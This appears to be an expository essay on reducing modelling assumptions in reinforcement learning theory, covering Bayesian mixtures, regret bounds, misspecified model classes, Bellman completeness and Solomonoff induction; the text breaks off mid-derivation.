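# Reducing modelling assumptions in reinforcement learning

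## What a learning agent has to assume

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies agents that learn by trial and error. Such an agent acts in an unknown environment, receives observations and a numerical reward, and tries to collect as much reward as it can. Mathematicians can prove that many such agents eventually behave well, but the proofs usually assume that the agent starts with a list of hypotheses about its environment and that the true environment is on the list. A program that plays a board game can easily satisfy this assumption, but an agent in the physical world almost certainly cannot, because the world is far more complicated than any model the agent could run.

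Several lines of work in learning theory and decision theory try to weaken the condition that the agent's list of hypotheses includes the true environment. Some enlarge the list to include every environment that a computer program could simulate. Others don't require a true hypothesis, and either compare the agent with rival strategies or let its hypotheses describe only part of the environment. All of them start from the same standard theory.

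### The agent and its environment

Leike's doctoral thesis at the Australian National University, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), sets out the general problem. At each time step, the agent chooses an action from a finite set, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The *history* is the complete record of actions, observations and rewards so far. A *policy* is a rule for choosing the agent's next action, possibly at random, based on the history. An *environment* is a rule that gives the probability of the next observation and reward, given the history and the latest action.

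This definition of an environment makes few assumptions. The agent may be unable to observe some information about the environment, the environment may have infinitely many states, and a reward may depend on an action taken a million steps earlier. The definition does assume that the agent and environment are clearly separate and influence each other only through actions and percepts. Leike considers that accurate for a program that plays chess or Go, but often false for an agent whose own computer is part of the world it acts in.

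An agent that lives forever can collect infinite reward, so the theory discounts the future. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, use the common geometric form. For a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the *value* of a policy is the expectation of

(1 − γ) × (r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …),

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on. The factor (1 − γ) keeps the value between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, everything after the next 459 steps contributes at most 1% of the total, and this stretch of 459 steps is the agent's *effective horizon* at the 1% level. The *optimal value* is the highest value that any policy can reach from the present history.

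### Prior, mixture and grain of truth

If the agent knew the true environment, which the literature writes as μ, it would only have to plan. A Bayesian agent that does not know μ begins with a *model class*, a set of candidate environments, and a *prior*, which gives each candidate ν a weight w(ν) such that the weights sum to 1. The *Bayes mixture* ξ is the average of all the models, weighted by the prior:

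ξ(percepts | actions) = Σ w(ν) · ν(percepts | actions).

After each step, the agent updates the models' weights using Bayes' rule. A model's posterior weight is its prior weight times the probability it assigned to the percepts so far, divided by the probability the mixture assigned to them. If a model assigned those percepts twice the probability that the mixture did, its posterior weight is twice its prior weight. A weight of zero stays at zero whatever the agent observes, so the agent can never adopt a hypothesis that its prior leaves out.

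A learning problem is *realizable* if the true environment is in the model class. The agent has a *grain of truth* if its prior gives the true environment a probability above zero. Most of this theory uses a countable class in which every model has positive prior weight, and the two conditions are then equivalent. With an uncountable class, a problem can be realizable without the agent having a grain of truth. For example, suppose a coin has an unknown bias and the agent's prior is uniform over all biases between 0 and 1. The true bias, say 0.7, is in the class, but the prior gives any single value probability zero.

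The mixture for this coin is Laplace's rule, which after n tosses with h heads gives the next head a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2). Its forecasts for the next few tosses converge to the true bias, but its beliefs about the infinite future do not converge to the truth. If the true bias is 0.7, the share of heads tends to exactly 0.7 with probability 1, yet Laplace's rule gives this event probability 0 after any number of tosses. Leike cites a result by Daniil Ryabko that no other predictor avoids this problem for all biases at once.

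Absolute continuity is a weaker assumption than a grain of truth. The true distribution is *absolutely continuous* with respect to the agent's beliefs if every event to which the beliefs give probability zero also has true probability zero, including events about the infinite future. A grain of truth implies this because the mixture gives every event at least w(μ) times its true probability. The converse fails, and Leike gives a counterexample. The agent believes in a fair coin, but the real process produces a 1 with probability 2/3 at each step until the first 0 appears, and is a fair coin from then on. On a run of t ones, the agent's probability divided by the true one is (3/4)ᵗ, which eventually falls below any positive constant, so the agent's beliefs cannot contain the truth with positive weight. Absolute continuity still holds, because a 0 eventually appears with probability one, and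 after that the agent's forecasts are exactly right.

### What a grain of truth buys

Every term in the mixture is non-negative, so the mixture is at least as large as any one of its terms. If the truth has prior weight w, then for every history

ξ(history) ≥ w · μ(history).

Taking logarithms turns this into a bound on forecasting error. A forecaster's *log loss* is −log₂ p bits when something happens to which it gave probability p, so it is one bit for a probability of 1/2 and two bits for 1/4. Summed over all steps, the mixture's log loss exceeds that of a forecaster who knows the truth by at most log₂(1/w) bits, which is log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, for w = 0.01. This bound holds for every history, not just on average, and does not grow with the number of steps.

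In a deterministic environment, the bound limits how many mistakes the agent can make. Suppose the agent always predicts the symbol with the highest probability under the mixture. When it is wrong, the symbol that occurred had a probability of at most 1/2, so the mixture's probability for the history at least halves while the true probability stays at 1. With w = 0.01, the agent can make at most six mistakes, because a seventh would push the mixture's probability below 0.01.

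In a noisy environment, even a forecaster who knows the truth keeps making errors, and the number of extra errors the agent makes can grow. Leike derives a bound from earlier work by Marcus Hutter showing that if the informed forecaster expects E errors, the mixture expects at most 2k + 2√(2kE) more, where k is the natural logarithm of 1/w. For w = 0.01 and E = 1,000, the bound allows about 201 extra errors, or a fifth of E. For E = 1,000,000, it allows about 6,080, or 0.6% of E.

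None of this determines *when* the agent makes its mistakes. Two models may agree for a million steps and then disagree, and the agent may still have most of its 6.64 bits left to lose at that point. In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about the long run that requires only absolute continuity. With true probability one, the largest difference between the agent's probability and the true probability of any event, given the history so far, goes to zero as the history grows. This includes events that concern the entire infinite future, and it is called *merging of opinions*. In Leike's example, an agent with a grain of truth lives in a world where all ravens are black. Its confidence that all ravens are black tends to 1, although it only ever sees finitely many of them. The theorem gives no rate. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer later proved that absolute continuity is also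 necessary for merging this strong, apart from a mild side condition about finite histories, so anyone who assumes less has to accept a weaker kind of convergence.

Merging has a serious limitation for an agent that acts, because the agent's history contains only the percepts that followed its own actions. The theorem compares the mixture's forecasts with the true probabilities under the policy the agent actually follows. The agent's estimate of that policy's value converges to the true value, but the agent need not learn how much reward other policies would have earned.

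An agent repeatedly chooses between two levers. The left one always gives a reward of 0.5. The agent has two models of the right one, which say that it always gives 1 (prior weight 0.3) or always gives 0 (weight 0.7). The discount factor is γ = 0.5. If the agent tries the right lever, it either gets 1 and stays there, for a value of 1, or gets 0 and returns to the left lever, for a value of 0.25. The expected value is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.475. Pulling left forever has a value of 0.5, so an agent that maximizes expected value never pulls the right lever. If the right lever actually gives 1, the agent's prior has a grain of truth, with weight 0.3 on the correct model, and the agent perfectly predicts everything it sees from the first step, but it permanently misses half of the available reward.

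A more patient agent, with γ above about 0.57, would have tried the lever, but patience does not solve the problem in general. Leike reports a proof by Laurent Orseau that covers any model class containing all computable environments. In at least one environment in such a class, an agent that maximizes expected value under its mixture judges its current strategy good enough and stops exploring, and its value stays 1/2 below the optimum from then on.

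### Regret and asymptotic optimality

A learning agent must therefore be judged by the rewards it earns as well as by its predictions. The *regret* of a policy after m steps is the highest expected total undiscounted reward that any policy could have earned in those steps in the true environment, minus the policy's own expected total. If regret is *sublinear*, meaning that it grows more slowly than m, the average regret per step goes to zero. Theorists usually call a class of environments learnable if some algorithm guarantees sublinear regret in all of them.

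The second standard is *asymptotic optimality*. A policy meets it in a class of environments if, in each of them, the gap between the optimal value and the policy's value goes to zero along the histories the policy produces. Strong asymptotic optimality requires this with probability one. A weaker form allows the gap to reappear occasionally as long as its running average goes to zero, and another requires only that the expected gap go to zero. Kim and Lee allow a tolerance, requiring that the gap come down in the long run to some small ε with probability one.

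Even these standards are hard to meet over broad classes of environments. A better path can open up late, so the agent must keep exploring forever, each time for a whole effective horizon, and it loses reward each time if nothing has changed. Tor Lattimore and Hutter proved that over all computable environments, no deterministic policy reliably gets the gap below any ε smaller than 1/4. Kim and Lee's agent avoids this limit because it takes a random action with a small fixed probability, and they can make ε as small as they like by choosing the agent's parameters.

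An agent can give up environment models and still need a grain of truth. The *model-free* agent in this result holds no hypotheses about the environment and directly predicts the reward that will follow each action. The proof still assumes that the agent's prior, which is now over predictors of future reward, gives positive weight to the predictor that is correct for the agent's own policy.

An agent can do well on either regret or asymptotic optimality while doing badly on the other. In an example from Leike, one lever gives a reward of 0 and the other gives 1, and the agent pulls the bad one at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. It does this 20 times in the first million steps, for a negligible regret of 20. But each time, its value drops below the optimum by at least 1 − γ, and this never stops, so the agent is not strongly asymptotically optimal. In the opposite and worse case, an agent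 has stumbled into a state where every future reward is 0. The optimal value from there is 0 and so is the agent's, so it counts as asymptotically optimal, even though its regret may grow by 1 at every step. This is because asymptotic optimality compares the agent only with what it could still achieve, while regret also counts rewards it can no longer reach.

### Why some assumption is unavoidable

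No deterministic learner can do well without some assumption about its environment. For any such learner with two actions, we can build an environment that contains a copy of the learner's rule. At each step, the environment computes which action the learner would take given the history so far, then gives a reward of 0 for that action and 1 for the other. The learner therefore never receives any reward. A policy that always takes the other action receives 1 at each step, so the learner's regret after m steps is m. If the learner is a computer program, then so is the environment.

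Leike presents a version for forecasters that goes back to Shane Legg, in which the next symbol in a sequence is always one that the forecaster considered no more likely than the alternative. By the count of mistakes above, a Bayesian forecaster that gave this sequence any positive prior weight w could make at most log₂(1/w) errors on it. But it makes an error at every step, so its prior must have given the sequence zero weight. This is true of every Bayesian forecaster that a program can run, however broad its model class.

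Randomizing helps only partly. Even if the environment cannot predict which action the learner will draw, it can compute the probability of each action and reward the less likely one. The learner then gets an average reward of at most 1/2 per step when 1 is attainable, so its regret still grows in proportion to time.

Some environments are adversarial, as when an opponent models the learner, but an averaging argument shows that a learner needs assumptions even without an adversary. Suppose that in each of ten rounds exactly one of two actions gives a reward of 1, and list all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences of winning actions. Averaged over the list, every learner scores exactly 5. After nine rounds, only two of the sequences fit what the learner has seen, one for each possible winner of the tenth round, so the first nine rounds give no information about the tenth. A learner that scores above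 5 on some sequences falls short on others by the same total. Results of this type are called *no-free-lunch* theorems. Most of these sequences look like noise and the world does not, but relying on that difference means making an assumption about the environment.

The second obstacle is the *trap*, a situation that the agent enters by an action and from which it can never recover the lost reward. Traps remain a problem even when the model class contains the true environment. Suppose an agent must choose between two unlabelled doors and can't leave once it has gone through one. Behind one door the reward is 1 forever, and behind the other, the trap, it is 0 forever. The two possible arrangements of the doors give two possible environments. As Leike points out, following Hutter, an agent that picks the left door has a regret of 0 after m steps in one environment and m in the other. An agent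 that tosses a coin has an expected regret of m/2 in both.

A grain of truth does not help here. If each arrangement has prior weight 1/2, the log-loss bound is one bit. The agent learns everything there is to know from its first reward, but by then it is already behind the door. Conditions on the prior concern what the agent can learn, and they do not guarantee that it avoids a trap before it has learned which arrangement it faces.

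Sublinear regret requires a further assumption about the environment itself. Leike uses *recoverability*, which compares an agent that has behaved optimally from the start with one that has followed any other policy until step t and then switches to the optimal one. The difference between the values they can expect from that point must go to zero as t grows, even for the worst such policy. If the environment is recoverable and the discount function is suitably regular, any policy whose expected gap to the optimal value goes to zero has sublinear regret. The strength of the assumption depends on the discounting. If the effective horizon lengthens with time, any finite environment is recoverable if the agent can get from each state to every other. Under geometric discounting the horizon stays the same length, and many such environments are not recoverable, because getting back to a good state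 may take too long relative to the horizon.

### Two ways to assume less

There are two broad ways to weaken the demand for a true model. The first is to enlarge the model class so that it is more likely to contain the truth. This takes little extra data, at least for prediction. With N models of equal weight, the extra log loss is at most log₂ N bits, so going from a hundred models to a million raises the bound only from 6.64 to 19.93 bits. Computation grows much faster, because a straightforward mixture has to update every model at every step, and a million models take ten thousand times the work of a hundred. Leike calls the assumption of a true model "rather weak" once the class holds all computable environments, and notes that current physics offers no evidence of an incomputable universe. That is a fair defence of the assumption, but not of any agent one could build, because no program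 can compute the mixture over that class. A larger class also weakens the guarantees that are possible about reward. Once it includes both arrangements of the two doors, no policy can achieve sublinear regret in every member.

The second way is to keep the class manageable and accept a weaker guarantee than near-optimal reward in the true environment. The agent might be guaranteed to do nearly as well as the best policy on a fixed list, or to earn a certain level of reward whenever the environment has some partial regularity that the agent can describe. No hypothesis then has to be completely true. But the agent may still earn little reward, because the best policy on the list may be poor, and a level of reward that can be guaranteed across many possible environments may be far below what the agent could earn in the actual one.

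Weakening an assumption requires more computation, more data or a weaker guarantee. Computation is usually the first limit designers reach. In practice, most keep a small model class, often one they know to be false, and rely on the agent to learn something useful from it anyway.

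## Small model classes and what happens when the truth lies outside them

A small model class allows strong guarantees, provided it contains the true environment. In the simplest classes, the learner's regret grows only with the square root of time, and theorists know its size almost exactly.

### Regret when the small class is right

The smallest standard class consists of *bandits*, environments in which the reward depends only on the current action. They are named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". With A actions and T rounds, the best learners have a regret of order √(AT). A rough calculation explains this rate. To tell apart two actions whose average rewards differ by Δ, a learner has to try each about 1/Δ² times. If it divides T rounds equally among A actions, it tries each T/A times and cannot reliably detect a gap smaller than about √(A/T). If the gap is about that size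 and the learner picks the worse action in every round, its regret is about T × √(A/T), which equals √(AT). With ten actions and a million rounds, √(AT) is about 3,162, or 0.003 per round.

A finite *Markov decision process* (MDP) adds states. The agent sees the current state, and the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on that state and the agent's action. Theorists often divide time into episodes of H steps, after which the process restarts. For S states and A actions, *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2019) gives the best regret over T steps as √(H²SAT), ignoring constants and logarithms. A lower bound of the same order shows that no algorithm can do much better. Setting S and H to 1 gives the bandit rate.

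The factor √S can make the regret bound much larger when the class is widened. Suppose an agent receives a ten-bit observation at each step, and its designer suspects that the latest observation alone does not determine what happens next. Treating the last three observations as the state makes the Markov assumption more plausible, but it raises the number of states from 2¹⁰ = 1,024 to 2³⁰, or about 10⁹. The regret bound grows by a factor of 1,024, and the number of steps needed for a given average regret grows by a factor of 1,024², or about a million. With two actions and ten-step episodes, the formula gives an average regret of 0.1 after about 2 × 10⁷ steps in the smaller class and 2 × 10¹³ in the larger one.

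The usual solution is to assume that states and actions share some structure. In a *linear bandit*, the designer describes each action by d numbers, called features, and assumes that the expected reward is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. The regret is then of order d√T, however many actions there are. Jin and colleagues extend this to *linear MDPs*, in which the expected reward and the probabilities of the next state are both linear in the features of the current state and action. Their algorithm's regret is of order √(d³H³T), which does not depend on the number of states. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2022) improves this by a factor of about √(dH) and matches the known lower bound up to logarithmic factors. The agent can generalize from states it has visited to states it has never seen only because the designer has assumed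 that the same weights apply everywhere.

### Three sequences of coin tosses

Laplace's rule, (h + 1)/(n + 2), shows what can happen when such an assumption is false. Its model class contains every coin with a fixed bias and nothing else. If the sequence comes from such a coin, the rule works well. After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, for example, it gives heads a probability of 701/1,002, or 0.6996, on the next toss.

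Suppose the sequence alternates strictly between heads and tails, starting with heads. No coin in the class behaves like this, and the forecast settles at 1/2, the best any fixed bias can do. This is tolerable as a probability forecast, with a loss of about one bit per toss, but useless to an agent that must call each toss. After an even number of tosses, the forecast is exactly 1/2 and the next toss is heads. After an odd number, there has been one more head than tails, so the forecast slightly favours heads, but the next toss is tails. An agent that calls the likelier side and breaks ties in favour of tails is therefore wrong every time.

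In the third sequence the blocks double in length: 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails, 16 heads and so on. After the 16 heads, there have been 21 heads in 31 tosses, so the rule gives heads a probability of 22/33, or 2/3. The next 32 tosses are all tails. The rule favours heads for the first 11 of them, gives heads and tails equal probability for the twelfth, and favours tails for the remaining 20. By the end of the block it gives tails a probability of 43/65, or about 0.66, but the next 64 tosses are all heads.

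Here the forecast swings between about 1/3 and 2/3 forever, and the agent's calls are wrong about a third of the time. No member of the class is best in the long run, because the share of heads swings in the same way. Yet the sequence is easy to predict. An agent that always calls the same side as the last toss is wrong only once per block, or about 20 times in the first million tosses.

### A guarantee can stop at the edge of the class

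Laplace's rule behaves as one would expect outside its class, but low regret within a class does not guarantee this for every learner. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes a learner that chooses between a good action and a bad one, where the bad one incurs a loss of 1 each time, whatever the learner observes. The learner plays the bad action for as long as its observations alternate between 0 and 1, and switches permanently to the good action the first time the pattern breaks. In any bandit the pattern soon breaks, so the learner plays the bad action fewer than three times on average and has very low regret, but in an environment where the observations always alternate, it plays the bad action forever.

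A class of environments with finitely many hidden states would include the alternating one but would still leave out others, such as a sequence with a 1 at every position not divisible by a square greater than 1 (1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 10 and so on). A learner could have low regret throughout the wider class and still fail on this sequence. Such a pattern could easily occur in nature even though every model in the class assigns it an extremely low probability.

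These learners are contrived, as the essay concedes, and an agent that maximizes expected reward under a prior is less easily fooled. If its actions cannot affect its observations in any of its models, and at least one model gives every finite sequence of observations a positive probability, the agent never plays an action that is worse than another whatever it observes. This guarantee no longer holds once the prior includes models in which actions affect observations. Suppose the observations spell out, in Morse code, a promise of a long run of reward if the agent plays the bad action until a certain step. The agent complies, the reward does not arrive, and the observations then spell out an apology and another promise. Each promise belongs to a different hypothesis, so a broken one does not refute the next. Under some priors the agent keeps playing the bad action for most of its life, although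 none of its hypotheses contains a trap.

### Where a misspecified posterior goes

If the observations are independent draws from a single distribution p, we can say more about what a Bayesian agent ends up believing. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* from p to a model q is the average extra log loss of forecasting with q instead of p:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) · log₂(p(x)/q(x)).

Each observation shifts the posterior log odds between two models by, on average, the difference between their divergences from p, measured in bits. If the class is finite and a single model has the smallest divergence, the posterior therefore concentrates on that model.

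The closest model can still lead to bad decisions. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.7, and the agent's only two models give heads 0.5 and 0.95. Their divergences from the truth are about 0.12 and 0.47 bits, so after 100 tosses the odds have typically moved by a factor of about 30 billion in favour of 0.5. The agent can now bet on each toss, at a price of 0.6 for a payout of 1 if the coin lands heads. It values the bet at 0.5 and refuses, giving up an average of 0.1 per toss forever. The other model is further from the truth but would have led it to accept. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, note that the closest model is often of no interest in itself and is useful only if it also suits the task. For an agent that sees only the results of its own actions, the best-fitting model may also be badly wrong about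 actions it rarely takes.

With an infinite class, the posterior may not reach the closest model. In their simplest experiment, Grünwald and van Ommen toss a fair coin to generate each data point. If it lands heads, they draw x uniformly between −1 and 1 and set y to random noise around zero; if it lands tails, they set both x and y to zero. The learner fits polynomials of degree up to 50 and wrongly assumes that the noise is equally large at every x, when half the points have no noise. The simplest model in the class still has the correct average, y = 0 everywhere. It also has substantial prior weight and is the closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence.

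As data accumulate, the posterior moves to ever more complex polynomials and predicts y badly, even though the noiseless points lie exactly on the right curve. When the noise really is uniform, ordinary Bayesian inference does very well in the same setting, so the false assumption causes the failure.

This happens because log loss differs from other measures of success. A Bayes mixture's log loss exceeds that of any model ν in the class by at most log₂(1/w(ν)) bits, even if all the models are false. But a mixture of poor models can have a lower log loss than the best single model. Here the complex curves can agree near x = 0 and disagree elsewhere, so their mixture approximates the uneven noise, which no single model can do. The posterior therefore gives these curves more weight, even though the mixture's average prediction of y is bad.

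Grünwald and van Ommen fix the problem by raising the likelihood in Bayes' rule to a power η, called the learning rate. Setting η = 1 gives ordinary Bayesian updating, and setting η = 0 leaves the prior unchanged. Their method, SafeBayes, chooses η from the data and then predicts well. In a run with 100 points, it settled on an η of about 0.4. Their evidence is experimental, and they leave open how often real data cause the same failure. Grünwald and John Langford had earlier proved inconsistency, though in a more artificial problem. The fix also loses some of the appeal of Bayesian inference, because the right η depends on the unknown truth and the task, and choosing it by Bayesian means did not work in Grünwald and van Ommen's experiments.

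### Models that are nearly right

A designer may accept that the class is false but hope that some member is close to the truth. Guarantees for this case add a term for the model error. If every transition probability in an MDP is within ζ of a linear one, then the regret of the algorithm by Jin and colleagues is of order

√(d³H³T) + ζdHT.

The error ζ is measured in *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. The second term grows linearly with T, so the average regret no longer goes to zero. With d = 10, H = 10 and ζ = 0.001, the model error contributes 0.1 per step. After about 10⁸ steps its contribution exceeds the first term, and more data hardly improve the guarantee. With ζ = 0.01 it contributes 1 per step, which is the maximum reward per step.

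The error must also be small for every state and action. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) object that realistic approximations often break down outside particular regions. A model of a car's motion may be excellent on dry roads and very inaccurate on ice, and a uniform bound has to use the error on ice even if the car never drives there. They add that most of this work concerns model-free learners. Widening the class until the error vanishes is also impractical, because an exact Markov description of the physical world would need astronomically many states. Appel and Kosoy therefore turn to robust models, which leave part of the environment unspecified.

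Small errors can also make learning extremely slow. In *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) consider a tree in which the agent chooses left or right at each level. One end state gives a reward of 1 and all the others give 0. With 20 levels there are 2¹⁹ = 524,288 end states, and an agent without further information has to try about half of them on average to find the reward.

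The agent then receives features that look informative. Each state gets a random vector of d numbers with length 1. In high dimensions such vectors are almost perpendicular, so their dot product is close to 0, while the dot product of a vector with itself is 1. If we use the winning state's vector as the weights, the linear formula correctly gives that state a value of 1 and every other end state a value near 0. For 524,288 states, about 10,500 features are enough to keep every error below 0.1. But the same features work equally well whichever end state wins, so they do not reveal where the reward is.

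The general theorem covers an agent whose features predict the value of every policy to within δ. To find a policy within 1/2 of the best with probability 0.9, the agent needs a number of episodes at least proportional to the smallest of the number of states, 2ᴴ and exp(dδ²/16). When δ is above roughly √(H/d), this number grows exponentially with the length of the episode. This holds even if the agent has a complete map of the tree, because the unknown reward alone makes the problem hard. In deterministic environments like this one, a polynomial number of episodes would be enough if the agent had exact linear features for the optimal values.

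Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, reply that approximate features are useful if one accepts a larger final error. They study a bandit whose rewards are within ε of a linear function of d features. To get within about ε of the best action, an agent may have to try nearly every action, as in the tree. But to get within slightly more than 2ε(1 + √(2d)), it needs at most 4d·log log d + 16 trials, however many actions there are. With d = 100 and ε = 0.01, about 627 trials are enough to get within about 0.3 of the best action.

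The method chooses a small set of actions whose features represent all the others well, tries those, and fits a linear function by least squares. Extrapolating from the chosen actions to the rest magnifies the error by at most about √(2d). With noisy rewards and k actions, the regret over n rounds is of order √(dn·log(nk)) + εn√d·log n, and the method does not need the value of ε in advance.

The positive and negative results are consistent. In the tree example, with about 10,500 features and errors of 0.1, the reply guarantees only that the loss is at most about 29, which is uninformative because the entire reward is 1. Approximate features help only when their error is small compared with 1/√d. Ordinary supervised learning does not magnify errors in this way, because the test cases come from the same distribution as the training data and only the average error counts. An agent looking for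 the best action, by contrast, tends to pick actions whose value it overestimates.

For full reinforcement learning, Lattimore and colleagues assume a simulator that the agent can start from any state and action. The final error is of order ε√d/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. If γ = 0.99 and d = 100, that is 100,000ε, while the total discounted reward is at most 100. The features' error ε must therefore be well below 0.001 for the guarantee to be informative. Lattimore and colleagues left open whether an agent without a simulator could do as well.

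*No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025) gives a weaker condition for bandits, under which the model's error on each action can be up to a fraction ρ of the gap between that action's reward and the best reward. With ρ = 0.5 and a best reward of 1, the model may be wrong by 0.4 about an action worth 0.2, but it must be exact about the best action. The model then values the poor action at 0.6 at most, so it still ranks the best action first. For small enough ρ, the linear regret term disappears. The condition suits a designer who knows roughly what good behaviour looks like. It helps much less if the model is wrong about the best actions.

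Most results from 2026 still use uniform errors. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) studies contextual bandits, in which the agent sees a description of the situation before each choice, and its regret bound includes a term for the worst error over all situations and actions. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) studies agents that incur a penalty for departing from a reference policy. Its bounds likewise separate the difficulty of learning from the model error, and it leaves to future work the case where the error is small only along the agent's own policy. It also cites studies of reinforcement learning from human feedback suggesting that the penalty alone can fail when reward errors are occasionally very large.

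### When a larger class is worse

In ordinary Bayesian prediction, adding a model to the class costs a little prior weight and can do no other harm to the log-loss bound. This is not true of value-based methods, the model-free learners that estimate how much reward will follow each action in each state. Such a learner starts with a guess f and improves it with the *Bellman backup*:

(𝒯f)(s, a) = expected reward + expected value of max f(s′, a′) over actions a′,

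where s′ is the next state. The learner can store only functions from its class, so it replaces f with the member of the class that best fits the backup.

Realizability here means that the class contains the optimal value function. Convergence proofs usually also need *Bellman completeness*, which means that the backup of every function in the class is also in the class. A linear MDP satisfies this because its rewards and transition probabilities are linear in the features, which makes the backup of any function linear too.

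In a small example, room A leads to room B, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. There are no choices, so a value function is a pair of numbers, one for each room, and the correct pair is (1, 1). A class containing only (1, 1) is complete, since the backup of (1, 1) is itself. Now we add the pair (0, 0). Its backup is (0, 1), because A's new value is the old value of B, which is 0, and B's new value is its reward of 1. The pair (0, 1) is not in the class, so the class is no longer complete, even though it still contains the correct pair.

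Suppose the learner starts from (0, 0), and two thirds of its data come from A. It has to approximate (0, 1) by either (0, 0), which is wrong about B, or (1, 1), which is wrong about A. Least squares favours (0, 0) because A appears more often, so the learner stays at (0, 0) however much data it gets. It would accept a reward of 0.5 for staying out of A, although entering A is worth 1. Adding (0, 1) to the class solves the problem, because the learner can then move from (0, 0) to (0, 1) and on to (1, 1).

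*Finite-Time Bounds for Average-Reward Fitted Q-Iteration* (2025) defines the *inherent Bellman error*, which measures how far a class is from being complete. It is the largest distance, over all functions in the class, between a function's backup and the nearest function in the class. In the example, the new function raises the inherent error from 0 to 1. As *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) points out, a richer class may violate completeness more than a smaller class inside it, so a designer whose class fits badly can't simply choose a richer one, as they could in supervised learning. Li (2025), in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, instead requires only that the learner do nearly as well as the best policy in a given class, which need not contain an optimal policy.

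According to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), designers can rarely verify the condition in advance, and errors compound through repeated backups when the class does not fit. Many proofs use a second, richer class to hold the backups, as *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes. This makes the condition easier to meet but leaves the designer with two classes to choose. Even when completeness holds, computation can be an obstacle. *End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions* (2026) assumes that a linear class is complete and addresses the computational problem, but only where the current state and action fully determine the next state.

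Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, tried to prove that completeness is necessary for learning from a fixed set of data, but found that simple constructions with a few states could not show it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) now describes realizability alone as provably insufficient for value-based methods. The class must be complete, or the data must cover the states that a good policy visits.

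Chen and Jiang show that an agent with explicit environment models needs no separate completeness condition if it learns from suitably varied data and its finite model class contains the true environment. The agent can compute the optimal value function of each model, and then the backup of each of these functions under each model. With N models this gives at most N² backups, which include all the correct ones because one of the models is true. The logarithm of the number of functions, which governs how much data the learner needs, at most doubles. However, the designer must again supply a class that contains a full and correct description of the environment.

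## Covering every computable environment: Solomonoff induction and AIXI

A designer who doubts that any small class contains the true environment can instead include every environment that a computer program could simulate. There are only countably many programs, so a prior can give each of these environments a positive weight. Ray Solomonoff proposed such a prior for prediction in 1964, and in 2000 Marcus Hutter used it to define a reinforcement learning agent, AIXI. No computer can compute either the prior or AIXI exactly, but some versions are much closer to being computable than others.

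### Levels of computability

A function is *computable* if a program can output its value to any requested accuracy. It is *lower semicomputable* if a program can produce rising estimates that converge to the value, even if we can never tell how close they are. It is *limit-computable* if a program can produce estimates that converge to the value but may go up and down, again even if we can never tell how close they are.

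The standard example is the halting problem. Let h be 1 for a program that eventually stops and 0 for one that runs forever. Alan Turing proved that no program computes h, but h is lower semicomputable. We start with an estimate of 0, run the program, and change the estimate to 1 if the program stops. The estimate ends up correct in every case, but if the program is still running after a year, we can't tell whether 0 is the final answer. The ratio of two lower semicomputable quantities is often only limit-computable, because our estimate of the ratio rises when the numerator's estimate increases and falls when the denominator's does.

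Some functions are even harder to compute, and a program could approximate them only with a device that solves the halting problem. Leike and Hutter (2015) argue in *On the Computability of AIXI* that any ideal of a perfect agent should be limit-computable, because otherwise no ordinary program can approximate it and it is useless as a guide to practical research.

### The universal prior

The *Kolmogorov complexity* K of a string is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it on a fixed universal machine, meaning a machine that can simulate any other. A string of a million zeros has a very short program. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves, because there are fewer than 2ⁿ programs shorter than n bits. For example, fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than 10 bits shorter than itself.

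The complexity K(ν) of an environment ν is the length of its shortest program, and the universal prior gives ν a weight of about 2^−K(ν). An environment with a 10-bit program gets a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 20-bit program about one in a million. The weights sum to at most 1 as long as no program is the beginning of a longer one. Leike connects the prior with Ockham's razor, because it gives more weight to simple explanations, and with Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits the data.

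Some programs fall silent. One might print a 1 and then run forever without printing anything else. It gives probability 1 to sequences that start with 1, but probability 0 to both 10 and 11. A *semimeasure* allows for this by requiring only that

ν(x) ≥ ν(x0) + ν(x1)

for every string x, where an ordinary probability distribution would require equality. We can't simply exclude the programs that fall silent, because identifying them would mean solving the halting problem. The class therefore consists of all lower semicomputable semimeasures, which a program can list.

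Solomonoff's prior M is the mixture of this whole class. Equivalently, M(x) is the probability that the universal machine's output begins with x when its program is a sequence of random coin tosses. M is lower semicomputable, but a forecast of the next symbol is a ratio of two values of M, and Leike and Hutter classify such forecasts as only limit-computable. If we remove the programs that stop producing output, the result is not even limit-computable for some universal machines.

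### How well the universal prior predicts

The universal prior has a bound on its total prediction error. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, gives a short derivation for environments that never fall silent. Let μ be the true environment and ξ the mixture, and define the squared error of one forecast as

Σ (μ(e) − ξ(e))²,

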